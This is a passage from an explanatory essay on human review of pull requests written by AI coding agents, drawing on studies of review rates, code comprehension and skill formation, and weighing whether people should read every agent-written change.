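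Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) report in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that 61% of agents' pull requests got no review. That figure mostly reflects which projects the agents worked on. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's got no review. Their counts imply that a person took part in reviewing about 30% of each kind. But a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as "fix this", compared with under 2% of those on human-written ones.

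None of these records measures how carefully anyone read, but a manager can test that by planting faults. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect some changes when one reviewer approves many in a row. An approver who can't follow a change should be able to say so and have the author split it up or explain it. If the team treats that as a delay to avoid, the approver will sign off without reviewing the change.

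### Whether people lose the ability to review

People know code less well when they didn't write it. For *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), Oertel, Klünder and Hebig had 35 students, academics and professional developers each write one short program themselves and another with an AI chatbot. The researchers then put faults into both programs and into a third that the participants had never seen.

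| Program | Faults found | Average time per fault |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the participant | 88.5% | 37 seconds |
| Written with AI | 80% | 60 seconds |
| Never seen before | 66.9% | 109 seconds |

Writing with AI took about 15 minutes instead of 25, and for programs this short, that saved much more time than participants later lost finding faults. But a person reviewing an agent's pull request is usually in the situation shown in the third row, having neither written the code nor watched someone write it. Participants who copied most of their code from the chatbot and put little of their own into the prompts were also worse at finding faults in it.

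AI can also keep people from learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant on tasks using an unfamiliar Python library. More than half had at least seven years' experience. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group scored 50% and the other group 67%, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group wasn't significantly faster at the tasks.

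How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it for explanations, or questioned it about code it had written, averaged between 65% and 86%, while those who left the writing or debugging to it averaged between 24% and 39%. People chose how to use it, so keener learners may have asked more questions.

Oertel and colleagues measured how well people knew a particular program, and Shen and Tamkin measured a skill that people didn't gain, so neither experiment shows that skilled programmers get worse when they stop writing code. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that randomized experiments have mostly been small and involved people who are still learning.

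The evidence that programmers lose skills they already had is mostly anecdotal. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026), which analyzes online discussions among developers, includes descriptions of collective deskilling. One commenter called it a "Catch-22" that using AI well takes experience people can get only by working without it. Agarwal and colleagues found similar worries in blog posts and forum threads and built a theory from them that shallow reviews leave people less able to review well later, which they present as a set of claims to test. The worry is plausible, since most skills fade without practice, but these studies did not measure how fast programming skills fade or whether reading code is enough to maintain them.

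### What else people lose when they stop reviewing

Code review also teaches people, spreads knowledge of the code and makes more than one person feel responsible for it. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) found that engineers felt accountable to the team as well as to themselves when they reviewed one another's work, but mainly to their own standards when the reviewer was an AI. Review also makes it hard to alter a product in secret, though it is easier if one person controls both the writing agent and its reviewer.

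Some of the teaching in code review disappears even when a person still reviews the change. Rahman and colleagues asked people how they communicate when reviewing AI-written changes, and 27.7% of the 195 who gave a substantive answer described being more direct and teaching less. Teaching less makes sense if the author is an agent that won't remember the lesson. But a junior developer may have submitted the agent's work, and would have learned from an explanation.

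Monperrus argues that agents can pass on knowledge by writing explanations and updating documentation, though he concedes that teams would need pair programming and mentoring to replace the informal conversations. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *The code review is dead... long live the code review*, recommends that teams regularly read some agent-written code together, to understand it rather than to find bugs. Neither source offers evidence that these substitutes work as well as review did, but a team could test them by asking engineers to explain or repair code that agents wrote months earlier.

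### Should a person read every change?

The best argument for having a person read every change is that any other policy relies on someone having predicted which changes are dangerous. The shop's policy sent a price change to agents because nobody remembered what depended on it. An engineer reading that change might have remembered. Regular reading also keeps people familiar enough with the code to judge a random sample, handle the cases agents pass to them and take over when agents fail. A team that stops reading may not notice it has lost these abilities until it needs them.

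The best argument against requiring people to read everything is that the requirement doesn't give them time to do it. When there is too much to read, they approve changes they haven't understood, and everyone else assumes that someone checked. This can be worse than openly leaving a change unread, because a team that knows nobody read it can add tests, release it to a few users first or make it easy to undo. Reading spelling corrections also takes time from reviewing payment code, where an engineer with two hours could run a change and try to break it.

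The first argument is stronger for teams that still have time to read everything. At LinearB's "elite" threshold, ten engineers could do so in a combined two hours or so a day, which is little time to spend on knowing their own product. A team whose agents produce more than it can read is better off writing down what it will leave unread, naming an owner for each part of the product, and spending its reading time on the changes that could do the most damage.
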